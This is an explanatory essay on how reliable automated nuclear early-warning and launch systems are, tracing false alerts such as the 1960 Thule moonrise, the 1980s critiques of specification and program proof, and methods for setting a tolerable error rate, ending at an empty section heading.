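# The reliability limits of automated nuclear weapons systems, and what error rates could be tolerated

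## Computers in nuclear forces and what counts as a failure

Nuclear-armed states use computers to detect missile attacks, carry orders from leaders to weapons, and guide the weapons in flight. The first two tasks belong to nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders learn of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. The early-warning system is the part that detects and reports a missile attack, using satellites, radars, computers and command posts. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that the American command and control network contains more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems. A computer error in most of these systems would be a nuisance, but in a few, at a bad moment, it could lead a government to fire nuclear weapons at a country that had not attacked, or leave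 it unable to respond to one that had.

Nuclear forces use computers mainly for speed. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive within 10, as Carter noted in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985). Borning concluded in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that nuclear forces could not do without computers, because such short warning times require automatic analysis of the sensor data. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have argued over whether the computers are reliable enough for this work and how their reliability could be determined.

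### The American warning sequence

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, timed each step of the American response to a Russian missile attack.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the rocket exhaust and sends the data to command posts | Machines |
| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Officers, using processed data |
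| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, the president gets a call and advisers join | Officers and officials |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | People |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets | Machines, with officers confirming |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates | The president |
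| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his identity; the Pentagon transmits the order | People, with software |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock their missiles | Crews, with software |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos | Machines |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | |

Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes much the same chain, drawing partly on interviews with a former head of Strategic Command. The satellites send their data to ground stations for processing. The results go at once to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, and to the Pentagon's command centre. The five radar sites are in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. The radars have a range of about 3,000 miles,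 so they can't detect a missile fired from Russia until roughly ten minutes after launch.

Software does much of the routine work. According to Saltini and colleagues, it generates an alert when sensor data cross preset thresholds, for example by showing a large heat signature or a ballistic path. Other programs merge the satellite and radar data, track the forces' readiness, present options to commanders and compose the launch message once a person has decided to send one. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that artificial intelligence would be central to modernising this data processing and decision support, and that human judgement would remain final.

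People still make the decisions. Officers judge how much to trust the data, and only the president can order a launch. Missile crews compare the codes in the order with codes in their own safes before they turn their keys. For land-based missiles, each crew's key turn counts as a vote. Five crews share each squadron of 50 missiles, and two votes are enough to fire, so the other three crews could refuse without stopping the launch. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

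To guard against a mistaken launch, two-sensor confirmation requires two physically different kinds of sensor to report an attack before anyone believes it. American documents call this "dual phenomenology". Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so sunlight glaring into an infrared sensor should produce nothing on a radar. Accounts differ over how early the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's timeline, the president has heard of the attack by minute nine, before the radars have detected anything, and Knight-Boyle warns that a president might order a launch before the ground systems can report. These accounts are compatible if the rule governs when officers may call an attack confirmed, not when they may alert the president. That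 reading is more likely for missiles fired from Russia, since little except satellite data is available in the first ten minutes.

Those minutes matter most under launch on warning, which means firing retaliatory missiles on sensor evidence, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate after explosions have confirmed it. Borning traced the appeal of launching early to the growing accuracy of missiles, which put silos and other fixed targets at risk. If a country launches in time, the incoming warheads hit empty silos. American policy uses the phrase "launch under attack", which NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear risks, explains as the option to fire after Russian missiles have launched and before they land. Other authors reserve that phrase for a launch that waits for stronger confirmation. On Blair's figures, waiting for radar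 confirmation leaves the president two to seven minutes to act on it, because the data arrive between minutes 10 and 15 and the president must decide by about minute 17.

### Russia and China

Russia has the same kinds of sensor. *Early warning*, from the independent Russian Nuclear Forces Project, lists operating radars at 11 sites and four satellites that may have been working in January 2026. Four satellites can probably cover every launch area, but reliable detection would probably take ten. Two centres, one south-west of Moscow and one in the Far East, process the satellite data and pass the results to a command centre at Solnechnogorsk.

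Soviet designers automated the warning message as far as they could. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), they first planned a visual channel alongside the automatic one, so that an operator could judge the missile situation, but later removed it. The chief designers argued that highly qualified specialists had written and repeatedly checked the decision algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be in any emotional state. American practice relies more on human judgment, with officers attaching a confidence level to the machine's report.

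After the warning message, the Soviet procedure was the more cautious of the two. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs it from memoirs, interviews and a few documents. The system classifies an alarm as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch, and it may report a massive launch up the chain of command automatically, before anyone evaluates it. The duty officer at the General Staff then sets up a conference call that is thought to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send a preliminary command from their portable terminals. Ryabikhin adds that permission to use nuclear weapons requires codes from at least two terminals.

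The preliminary command only switches on the channels that could carry a launch order. The Soviet General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has mentioned nuclear use in response to "reliable data" about a missile launch, which points to launch on warning. Podvig doubts that the procedure has changed much, because Russia still has no forward radars that would give its leaders more time. He also finds that the Soviet Union discussed a fully automatic version of Perimeter, the backup system known in the West as the Dead Hand, but never operated it that way.

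Much less is public about China. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, describes an "early warning counterstrike" capability that resembles launch on warning. According to a passage quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings from the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, China probably made progress towards this capability in 2024 and will probably keep training for it through the decade. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. Those times are close to the American ones, but they don't show which later steps Chinese officers carry out by hand.

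### False alerts and missed attacks

An early-warning system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false alert) or by failing to report a real attack in time for the warning to be of use (a missed attack).

False alarms and missed launches both depend on how a warning system classifies signals. A satellite's infrared sensor detects sunlight, the aurora and aircraft engines as well as rockets, so someone has to set the threshold at which a signal counts as a launch. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the system miss some launches, especially faint or unusual ones. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US Strategic Command manual, which later orders may have replaced. The manual describes the balance between performing the warning role and producing anomalous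 reports as adjustable, and adds that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

Combining sensors involves the same trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false report on a night without an attack and a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real attack, and that their errors are independent. If officers require reports from both, as in two-sensor confirmation, the chance of a false alert falls to 1 in 1,000,000, but the chance of a missed attack roughly doubles, to 1 in 50. If they accept a report from either, the chance of a missed attack falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a false alert roughly doubles, to 1 in 500. Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error, but a rule for combining existing sensors mostly reduces one kind while increasing the other.

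Spending longer checking a report also makes a false alert less likely but a late one more likely. The American military balances these risks differently for different missions. Short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field arrive so quickly that regional commanders follow a policy called "assured warning". Hayes explains that they take the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. For an attack on North America, the manual requires "unambiguous" information. Hayes suspects its drafters of wishful thinking because the word appears so often.

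The harm from each kind of error depends on how the forces use the warning. Carter pointed out that bombers and airborne command posts need warning to leave their bases before the first warheads arrive, while missile submarines at sea can do their job without it. A false alert that sends bomber crews to their aircraft wastes fuel and may alarm the other side, but one that sets off a launch is a catastrophe. A missed attack is worst for a country that relies on launching its silo-based missiles before they are hit, and less damaging for one that can retaliate from the sea.

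### Faults, failures and how to count them

Engineers distinguish faults from failures. A fault is a defect in a part, program or procedure, and it may go unnoticed for years. A failure occurs when the whole system does the wrong thing.

Hardware such as chips, antennas and cables breaks or wears out, and makers can often estimate how frequently by observing many identical parts. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it is present from the day it was written, exists in every copy, and does harm only when a particular combination of inputs arrives. The whole system also includes the operators and the procedures they follow. In June 1980, a faulty chip put false missile counts on American command-post screens, and the officers on duty dismissed them within minutes. The warning displays had failed, but the larger system for deciding whether to retaliate had not. A reliability figure therefore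 means little unless we know which system it covers and which wrong action it counts.

It also needs a standard for correct behavior. Borning observed that reliability in this setting includes whether the machine keeps running, whether it does what its designers intended, and even whether it does what they should have intended had they known more.

The first of the two main measures, the failure rate, is the expected number of failures per hour or year of operation. It suits systems that run continuously, such as early-warning systems, which could produce a false alert in any hour. If false alerts arrive independently at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). A rate of one per century therefore gives about a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alert in 50 years.

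The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system does the wrong thing when it is called on to act. It is the natural measure for missed attacks and for launch orders that fail to get through. Time out of service also raises this probability. A sensor that is down for nine hours a year would be unavailable for about one in 1,000 attacks if they came at random times, but an attacker who knew of the outage would strike during it.

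The same duty can be measured by failures per demand or by failures over time. Most of the missiles that American satellites detect are harmless to the United States, because they come from tests, space launches or other countries' wars. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at the Colorado base that runs the satellites. At three shifts a day, that is between 6,600 and 22,000 a year, and each is a demand on software and staff to recognise it correctly. If they wrongly reported an attack once in a million demands, 10,000 harmless launches a year would produce an average of one false alert per century, or roughly a 10% chance of one in any decade.

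### The critics of the 1980s and their three claims

Organised criticism of computers in these roles began in the early 1980s, largely among people who built computers. Computer scientists in California founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in 1981, and a British group, Computing and Social Responsibility, took up similar concerns. Much of the American argument was about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the programme because he believed that nobody could ever trust its software. Borning presented part of his work to a congress of physicians opposed to nuclear war before he published it in a computing journal. The American group made a half-hour teaching video in 1986. Bowyer's review of the video, *Reliability and Risk*, reports that it used false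 alerts to show how hard it is to build a computer that can replace human judgement.

The critics' case contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

The broadest claim is that perfect reliability is impossible. Hardly anyone disputes this. Carter, who wanted better command systems rather than fewer, accepted that uncertainty about how they would perform in a nuclear war could never be removed, and Strategic Command's own manual acknowledges that warning reports cannot be perfectly reliable. But the claim does not show that a system is unfit for use, since no machine is perfect and people reasonably rely on many of them. In the video Bowyer reviewed, a Strategic Defense Initiative official replied that the code "does not have to be error-free code, but fault-tolerant code". To show that an imperfect system is unfit, a critic has to name a tolerable error rate and argue that the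 system exceeds it.

A second claim is that nobody can show that the system is reliable enough, even if it is. Borning based this claim on the lack of realistic trials. As far as the public knew in 1987, the American and Soviet command systems had never been on high alert at the same time, and the most serious type of American warning conference had never met. More years of operation without a crisis would not resolve his concern, because the system would still be untested in the conditions that worried him.

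The third claim, that existing systems are not reliable enough, is about both the machines and the people who run them. Known false alerts support it, though less strongly than they appear to. Borning himself judged that the United States had come nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980, because people had time to notice that something was wrong. He was far less confident about the same errors in a crisis, when officers would be more willing to believe what their screens showed.

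The second claim can be true and the third false if a warning system is good enough but its owners have no way to prove it. Whether they should then rely on it depends on whether the burden of proof falls on the government that wants to use the system or on the critics who want it restrained.

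## Describing in advance everything the system must handle

The first step in judging whether a computer is fit for a nuclear task is to write a specification, a statement of what the system must do in each situation. For a missile-warning radar, the specification has to define which echoes count as a missile, how many of them should raise an alarm, and what the computer should do with echoes from everything else in the sky. Programmers work from this document, and testers compare the finished system with it.

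Borning considered specification the hardest problem in building command and control software, because the people who write the specification must foresee every circumstance in which the system might operate. The system's purpose is also reinterpreted several times before it becomes a program. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) imagined a chain that begins with a public that wants peace. The president takes this to require a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to require nuclear weapons, and the weapons designers ask for a system to monitor radar signals. Eventually a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. Everyone in the chain may follow their instructions and still produce a program that defeats the original purpose.

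Some critics in the 1980s argued that a specification for a task like missile warning could never be complete, however carefully it was written. Their standard example was a false alert on 5 October 1960.

### The moonrise at Thule

The alert came from a new radar station at Thule in Greenland, the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. The US Air Force had written the system's requirements in November 1957, within weeks of Sputnik's launch. According to Ray's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force aimed for 100 per cent reliability and wanted the network to work in all weathers and reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of the requirements does not mention the moon. Few engineers would have thought of it, because only a few years earlier a radar echo from the moon had seemed remarkable, as the Pentagon's research and engineering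 office recalled (DDR&E, 1961).

Thule had four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each sent out two fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960) describes a missile crossing both fans within seconds, which gave the computers enough information to work out its path. The designers had also planned movable tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but a spending limit removed them from the first phase of construction, and Thule did not have one until July 1961. When the moon rose on 5 October 1960, the station had been in initial operation for less than a week and had no tracking radar to check its detections. According to a NORAD history, it did not become fully automatic until the end of January 1961.

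A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. An echo from 3,000 miles, roughly the limit of Thule's range, takes about three hundredths of a second. An echo from the moon takes 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent out many more pulses, so the echo can look like the return of a recent pulse from something much closer. Coldwarscapes' *SAGE* (2011) quotes the historian Donald MacKenzie's explanation from *Mechanizing Proof*. As the echoes kept arriving, the software counted them as many objects instead of repeated sightings of one. Weaker beams leaking from the sides of the antennas also bounced off the moon and added to the apparent attack.

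MacKenzie's account also describes the scene at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado Springs, where Thomas J. Watson Jr., the president of IBM, was visiting the war room with two other business leaders. An indicator with five alarm levels hung above a map of Eurasia. One of the visitors recalled hearing that level one meant routine objects and level five meant an attack was likely. The number began to rise. Senior officers ran into the room when it reached four, and the staff hurried the visitors out when it reached five.

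The officers then noticed that the map of North America showed no ellipses. In an attack, ellipses should have marked where missiles would land and shrunk as the computers refined their predictions. The counter for minutes until impact was also blank, and the officers learned that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. The computer scientist Henry Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, writes that the Canadian air marshal in command took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. Ray gives a similar interval, but as the time between two radar reports. The radar reported an object in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, one in the upper fan, which is too slow a climb for any missile.

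Time's *Reaching for the Moon* credits Brainerd Holmes, the engineer in charge of the project, with recognising the moon from a telephone description of the signals. Engineers then stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. According to *BMEWS*, Gene McManus's (1996) memoir of working at Thule as a radar technician, the staff switched on a device called the Moon Gater when a moonrise was due in one of the radar's sectors. It changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half, so the receiver had moved to another frequency by the time an echo returned from the moon. This left the receivers slightly out of tune, and warning lights on the control panels regularly turned yellow.

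Accounts of the alert differ on how serious it was, and the official ones describe a calm response. Ray reports that NORAD treated the alarm as false because no impact predictions followed. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a 1975 study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, adds that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and missiles, did the same. Time describes bombers waiting on runways, and Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* reproduces a popular book's claim that crews scrambled aircraft and fuelled missiles. Estimates of the apparent attack range from "dozens" of missiles in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* to nearly 1,000 in Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*. The official histories drew on access to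 military records, but their sponsors had reason to play the event down. The dramatic versions are mostly later, and some contain errors. For example, McManus describes officers locking the doors of NORAD's bunker in Cheyenne Mountain, but Ray places the operations centre at that time in a building at Ent Air Force Base.

The accounts also disagree about what exposed the error. Smith wrote that common sense prevailed, because international tension was low, the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. The official histories mention only that officers noticed the missing impact predictions, which contradicted another part of the system. Both explanations are probably true, since MacKenzie's account includes both, but the official one is more encouraging for engineers. No radar specification would contain the knowledge Smith described, but programmers could have included a check for missing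 impact predictions without thinking of the moon.

Borning and later writers add that the system reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Ray mentions only the alarm level, and 99.9 per cent seems to have been what level five was supposed to mean. Such a figure can only account for the causes that the system's designers considered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance on any given day and would certainly trigger level five, while meteors and the aurora together have a 1 in 100 million chance of triggering it. When the alarm reaches level five, the probability of an attack is then 99.9 per cent. If the moon also triggers level five one day in ten, that probability falls to about 1 in 10,000.

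### Thompson's argument from unforeseen situations

Thompson wrote his article with the British group Computing and Social Responsibility. Its target was a plan to let expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, decide whether to launch missiles on warning. He could have argued that chips fail and programmers make mistakes. Instead he granted his opponents perfect hardware and a perfect program, and argued that the system would still fail:

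1. A system includes its sensors, its users and its surroundings as well as its hardware and software.
2. If the hardware never breaks and the software follows its specification exactly, the computer does whatever the specification requires.
3. The specification reliably requires the right action only in situations that its authors described in advance.
4. For a task such as recognising a missile attack, nobody can describe every relevant situation in advance.
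5. A situation will therefore arise in which a sound computer running a correct program does the wrong thing.
6. People usually correct such mistakes by using a system, seeing it fail and changing it, but after a mistaken launch it would be too late.

Thompson used an electricity bill to show how a correct program can do the wrong thing. A program subtracts the units a customer has already paid for from the units used, and sends a bill for the difference. If the customer has used nothing since the last payment, the program sends a bill for £0.00. The arithmetic is right, but the program has no rule against billing a customer who owes nothing. The company apologises, a programmer adds the rule, and the mistake does not happen again. His larger example was the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States and parts of Canada. By his account, every computer controlling the power grid worked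 as specified, but the specification did not cover the combination of generator problems that occurred.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody can describe every situation in advance. Thompson supported this claim by comparing an account balance, which has one meaning, with an infrared sensor reading, which could have many causes. Someone often needs to know the wider circumstances to tell those causes apart, and the number of possible circumstances has no obvious limit. He also rejected simulation as a substitute for experience, because the people who build the simulation rely on the same list of situations as the people who wrote the specification. A simulation would therefore leave out the moon if that list did.

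Time reported that the Thule radars "worked up to every specification", but the moon was only the first unexpected source of false reports. Passing vehicles and test equipment near the antennas also caused them, until engineers shielded the vehicles and moved the equipment into screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments later set off alarms at both Thule and the second site, in Alaska, and engineers installed another correction in July 1961. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* reports that on 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook an object from space for a submarine-launched missile, and senior officers held an emergency conference.

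Thompson concluded that reliable automatic launch on warning was impossible: "Not now, not in five years, not ever." He then proposed a general rule for which tasks computers should never perform alone. But his argument shows only that such a system would be fallible. He concluded from this that it would be unreliable, without saying how often it would fail.

### Smith's argument about models

Smith, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and at Stanford University, wrote his paper for a Budapest symposium on unintentional nuclear war. He traced the problem to the way computers represent anything. To write a program, someone first forms a model, a simplified description of the part of the world the program deals with. A traffic light, for instance, may depend on a model in which vehicles contain enough metal to trigger a detector under the road. Bicycles don't contain enough,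 so cyclists can wait a long time for a green light.

Every model must leave things out, because a complete model would be as complicated as the world. But a program's actions affect the real world, including the parts its model omits. When a computer controls the dose of a drug, for example, the drug enters a real patient, who has characteristics the model ignores. A program can therefore match its model perfectly and still do harm because of something the model leaves out.

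Smith distinguished the relationship between the program and the model from the relationship between the model and the world. Mathematicians can study the first precisely, but Smith said that no theory existed to show when a model was adequate. The moonrise exposed a failure of the model, because the designers' simplified version of the sky counted anything that returned a strong, repeated echo as a missile.

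Models can still be good, and people can test whether they are. Physicists and engineers compare their models with the world by experiment, and Smith accepted that people normally come to trust programs through long use. But experience provides evidence only about the kinds of conditions in which people have used the system, and it cannot give the guarantee that a mathematical proof does.

Smith used a refrigerator to show how much people leave unstated. A buyer might specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a maximum power, a price and a volume. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms, and so could a machine that weighed a ton or threw objects across the kitchen when someone opened the door. The description is also too strict, because a good refrigerator will fail to stay cold if its owner unplugs it or puts a working toaster inside. Human suppliers fill these gaps with common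 sense, which the programs of Smith's day lacked.

### What a program proof establishes

Smith's main target was program proof, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. By 1985 the Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on the technique, and its name, "proof of correctness", suggested that a proven program would do the right thing. Smith showed what was wrong with that name by asking for a program that factors numbers, meaning that it splits a number into smaller ones that multiply to give it. Here is a natural specification:

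*Given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C.*

A programmer writes a program that tries pairs of numbers until it finds two whose product is the number entered, and proves that every answer will meet this specification. The programmer then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, because 1 × 14 = 14, and the program could return 1 and the number itself for every number anyone enters. The specification did not rule out this useless answer because its author assumed nobody would want it.

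If the specification requires that neither A nor B equals 1, the program may still answer −1 and −14, which also multiply to 14. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 rules out that answer, but then 13 has no answer, so the specification must also state what the program should do with prime numbers. Each of these repairs depends on somebody recognising an answer as wrong. That is easy with factoring, because anyone can check a result in seconds and a wrong one does no damage.

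A proof still covers every input that the specification allows, including combinations that testers would never think of, whereas a test shows only what the program did with the inputs someone tried. A proof can also rule out whole classes of programming mistake. Smith added that trying to write a proof often exposes muddled thinking, because the author has to state the model explicitly.

A proof that a program meets its specification cannot show that the specification captures what people wanted, or that its model fits the world. Smith therefore proposed the name "relative consistency", since such a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. Borning made the same point about the 1960 alert: a proof that the Thule program met its specification would not have helped if nobody had thought of the moon. Mathematicians can prove some things about the specification itself, such as that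 it never contradicts itself and that it prescribes an action for every possible input. The Thule software could have passed both tests and still raised the alarm, since that was its prescribed action for the moon's echoes.

### Forty years of progress in proof

According to Smith, in 1985 programs of only a few hundred lines could be proved correct, while planners expected the American missile shield to need at least ten million lines. Two years later, Borning judged that the programs analysing satellite data were still far too complex to prove correct. The British Ministry of Defence was trying to apply the method to hardware. Its researchers developed a processor called VIPER with a formal specification and sought a proof that the design met it, as MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*.

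The largest advances came in programs that other programs depend on. In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor, met its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. It assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the processor, worked correctly. In the same year, Xavier Leroy's *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* described CompCert, a compiler proved to preserve the meaning of the programs it translates.

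Later tests of CompCert supported both Smith and the people he criticised. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to many compilers and found hundreds of bugs. The proven parts of CompCert had none of the kinds of translation error they found in every other compiler. But CompCert sometimes produced an instruction with a number too large for the processor's format. The proof was valid, but it relied on a formal description of the processor that omitted this limit. Another program caught the error before the code could run.

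The other obstacle was the human labour that proofs required. At seL4's rate, a proof for ten million lines of code would take about 23,000 person-years. AI is now reducing that labour. In 2025 a system from the company Harmonic solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its solutions in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. In 2026 AI systems also wrote machine-checked proofs of open problems in mathematics. Readers do not have to trust the AI, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The same method works for proofs about programs, so the labour that limited seL4 need not limit its successors.

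These advances remove much of Smith's objection about complexity and have greatly narrowed the gap between program and specification, but they have not narrowed the gap between model and world. Smith noted that mathematics is a special case because it studies abstract structures, so little lies outside the model. Everyone can agree on the statement of an Olympiad problem, but nobody has a comparable statement of what a missile attack looks like in every kind of weather and political situation, which a proof about Thule's software would have needed.

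His objection about people also still holds. Designers can't prove much about how operators will behave, so they tend to specify the machine's internal actions. They might prove that the computer raises the voltage on a certain line when it receives a certain signal, but this doesn't prove that a missile will launch only if an attack is real, which is what the government wants to know.

### From an incomplete specification to an error rate

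If every specification for missile warning is incomplete, the system's error rate is above zero. Science for the People's *Launch On Warning* reports that even supporters of launch on warning conceded this. But incompleteness alone does not show how high the rate is.

Suppose a specification omits several kinds of situation. If the *i*th kind occurs λᵢ times a year and leads to a wrong action with probability pᵢ, the failure rate from omissions is the sum of the products λᵢpᵢ. Thompson's argument shows that at least one product is greater than zero, but the total could still be one failure in a million years or one a week. The number of omissions doesn't determine the rate either, because a single omitted situation that causes a failure once a century adds as much to it as 10,000 that each cause one every million years.

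Ordinary use first exposes the omissions that cause frequent errors. The moon rises so often that the error at Thule appeared within days, and Borning expected most mistakes of this type to appear quickly once a system was in routine operation. The remaining mistakes show up less often, which helps, but some are rare only because the conditions that trigger them are rare. A mistake that appears only when both sides have put their forces on high alert could go unnoticed through decades of peacetime operation and then appear during a crisis. David Parnas made a related argument about missile-defence software, which nobody could test in a real war.

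Smith insisted that people also reason from partial models, and that a person with only a few seconds to decide on a nuclear launch should worry us for much the same reasons as a computer. He suggested finding ways to slow the weapons down. Incompleteness by itself is therefore no reason to prefer an officer to a machine. The case for the officer depends on whether he has information that the machine lacks, such as where Khrushchev is, and time to use it.

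The argument supports, at most, the conclusion that nobody can show a warning system is safe by pointing to a complete specification or a proof. Showing that it is safe requires some other way to estimate how often the omitted situations occur and how often the system mishandles them. Thompson and Smith show why that estimate is necessary, but neither supplies one.

### Doing nothing when a situation is unfamiliar

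Engineers can describe a missile attack in detail and program the computer to withhold an alarm whenever the data do not fit that description. They then do not need to list everything that might be mistaken for a missile.

This could have worked at Thule. McManus recalled that the angles and speeds of the moon's echoes did not match those of a real threat, and that the number of echoes overwhelmed the system. A rule that forbade level five until the computer had predicted at least one impact would have prevented the alarm. Since the rule concerns only the computer's own data, a modern programmer could prove that the software follows it.

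Such a rule will not catch every error, because an unforeseen cause can produce familiar data. In November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a false attack generated by test data designed to resemble a real one. A check for unfamiliar patterns would not have flagged it. Borning also warned that computers usually give no sign when they have exceeded their limits, so designers have to build in a test for unfamiliarity and decide how strict to make it. Systems that learn from data have the same problem in another form, because nobody writes out what counts as familiar.

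Doing nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar raises the chance of missing an attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system would detect 99 per cent of real attacks, but one attack in 20 would look unfamiliar enough for the new rule to suppress the alarm. If the two problems are independent, the chance of missing an attack rises from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. It could rise much further if attackers knew about the rule, because they would try to make their attack look unfamiliar. The figure of one in 20 assumes that they do not know.

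Wainstein and colleagues point out that an enemy could deceive the Thule radars, black them out, or avoid them by sending missiles on low or orbital paths. The Soviet Union began testing an orbital system in the late 1960s. American planners regarded a sudden radar blackout as a possible sign of attack, so it was meant to put officers on guard, whereas a computer programmed to be cautious would issue no warning after losing the same data.

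A system also has options between raising a full alarm and doing nothing. It can report an unfamiliar object to an officer, if the officer has time to investigate, or it can prompt a reversible action. In the 1960s, Strategic Air Command could send its bombers into the air on an ambiguous warning and call them back if the warning proved false. Wainstein and colleagues note that it could not call back its missiles after launch.

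## Setting a tolerable error rate for a nuclear task

Every warning system will sometimes be wrong, so its owners have to set a tolerable error rate, the highest rate at which they would still judge the system fit for its task. This rate depends on how much harm one error does, how many occasions for error arise each year, and how many years the system will serve.

### From harm to a rate

Suppose a government will accept an average of H deaths a year from some cause, and one error would kill C people. It can then tolerate an average of H/C errors a year. If the system makes n judgements a year, the probability of error in each can be at most H/(nC). Alternatively, the government can set a limit q on the chance of any error during T years of service. When q is small, that allows an average of roughly q/T errors a year.

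Reliability figures that sound high can fail such a test. A computer that decides once a day whether an attack is under way, and is right 99.9 per cent of the time, will make a mistake about once every 2.7 years.

Small yearly risks also add up over a long service life, so a risk of 1 per cent a year becomes about 39 per cent over 50 years. Keeping the 50-year risk to 1 per cent requires a yearly risk of no more than about 1 in 5,000. The computer that decides once a day could then make only one mistake in about 1.8 million decisions, a reliability of 99.99995 per cent. A system that has to recognise 10,000 harmless missile launches a year could make only one mistake in 50 million.

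The formulas do not determine what value of H or q the government should choose. In the 1950s the American military looked for an answer in records of natural disasters.

### The Army's comparison with natural disasters

In 1955 an Army study listed the major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years. Its analysts matched each one to the nuclear explosion that would have killed as many people or destroyed as much property. They reasoned that since the country had survived these disasters, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate.

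The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) turned the Army's rates into limits for individual weapons. If the country accepts A accidents a year from a stockpile of N weapons, each kept for L years, each weapon's probability of exploding by accident during its life can be at most A × L/N. For a hypothetical stockpile of 1,000 weapons, a ten-year life and a limit of one accident in 20,000 years, the limit is 1 in 2 million per weapon. The report also assumed, partly from what it called "educated guesses", that failing parts would cause only a tenth as many accidents as human error, so it set designers' limit for failing parts at a tenth of the total.

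In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman reconstructed the reasoning behind the report's peacetime accident limits. These ranged from one accident in 100,000 years for bombs above ten megatons to one in 20 years for weapons below one kiloton. Together, they allow an accidental nuclear explosion about every 17 years, usually a small one. The report checked these limits over only ten years, which Hellman thought far too short. It accepted a 92 per cent chance of no accident in ten years among weapons of one to ten kilotons, but over 50 years that chance falls to 67 per cent.

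Hellman also found an apparent mistake. Natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year, so if accidental explosions were to kill no more than that on average, a limit of one accident in 100,000 years implies that a single large bomb would kill 50 million people, roughly a third of the population at the time. He does not mention a possible explanation: the 1957 report set the peacetime limits at about a tenth of the disaster rate, which would reduce the implied toll to a more believable 5 million.

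Hellman applied the method to nuclear war without endorsing it. If a full-scale war would kill 100 million Americans and the country will accept 500 deaths a year, the tolerable risk of such a war is 1 in 200,000 a year. The Army's tenfold margin would lower it to 1 in 2 million.

The method works only if someone can estimate the maximum harm an error could cause. The 1957 report assumed that one accident would mean one explosion, but it also warned that officers might mistake the accident for an enemy attack and retaliate. The calculation left out the harm from the war that would follow.

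### Standards for airliners and warheads

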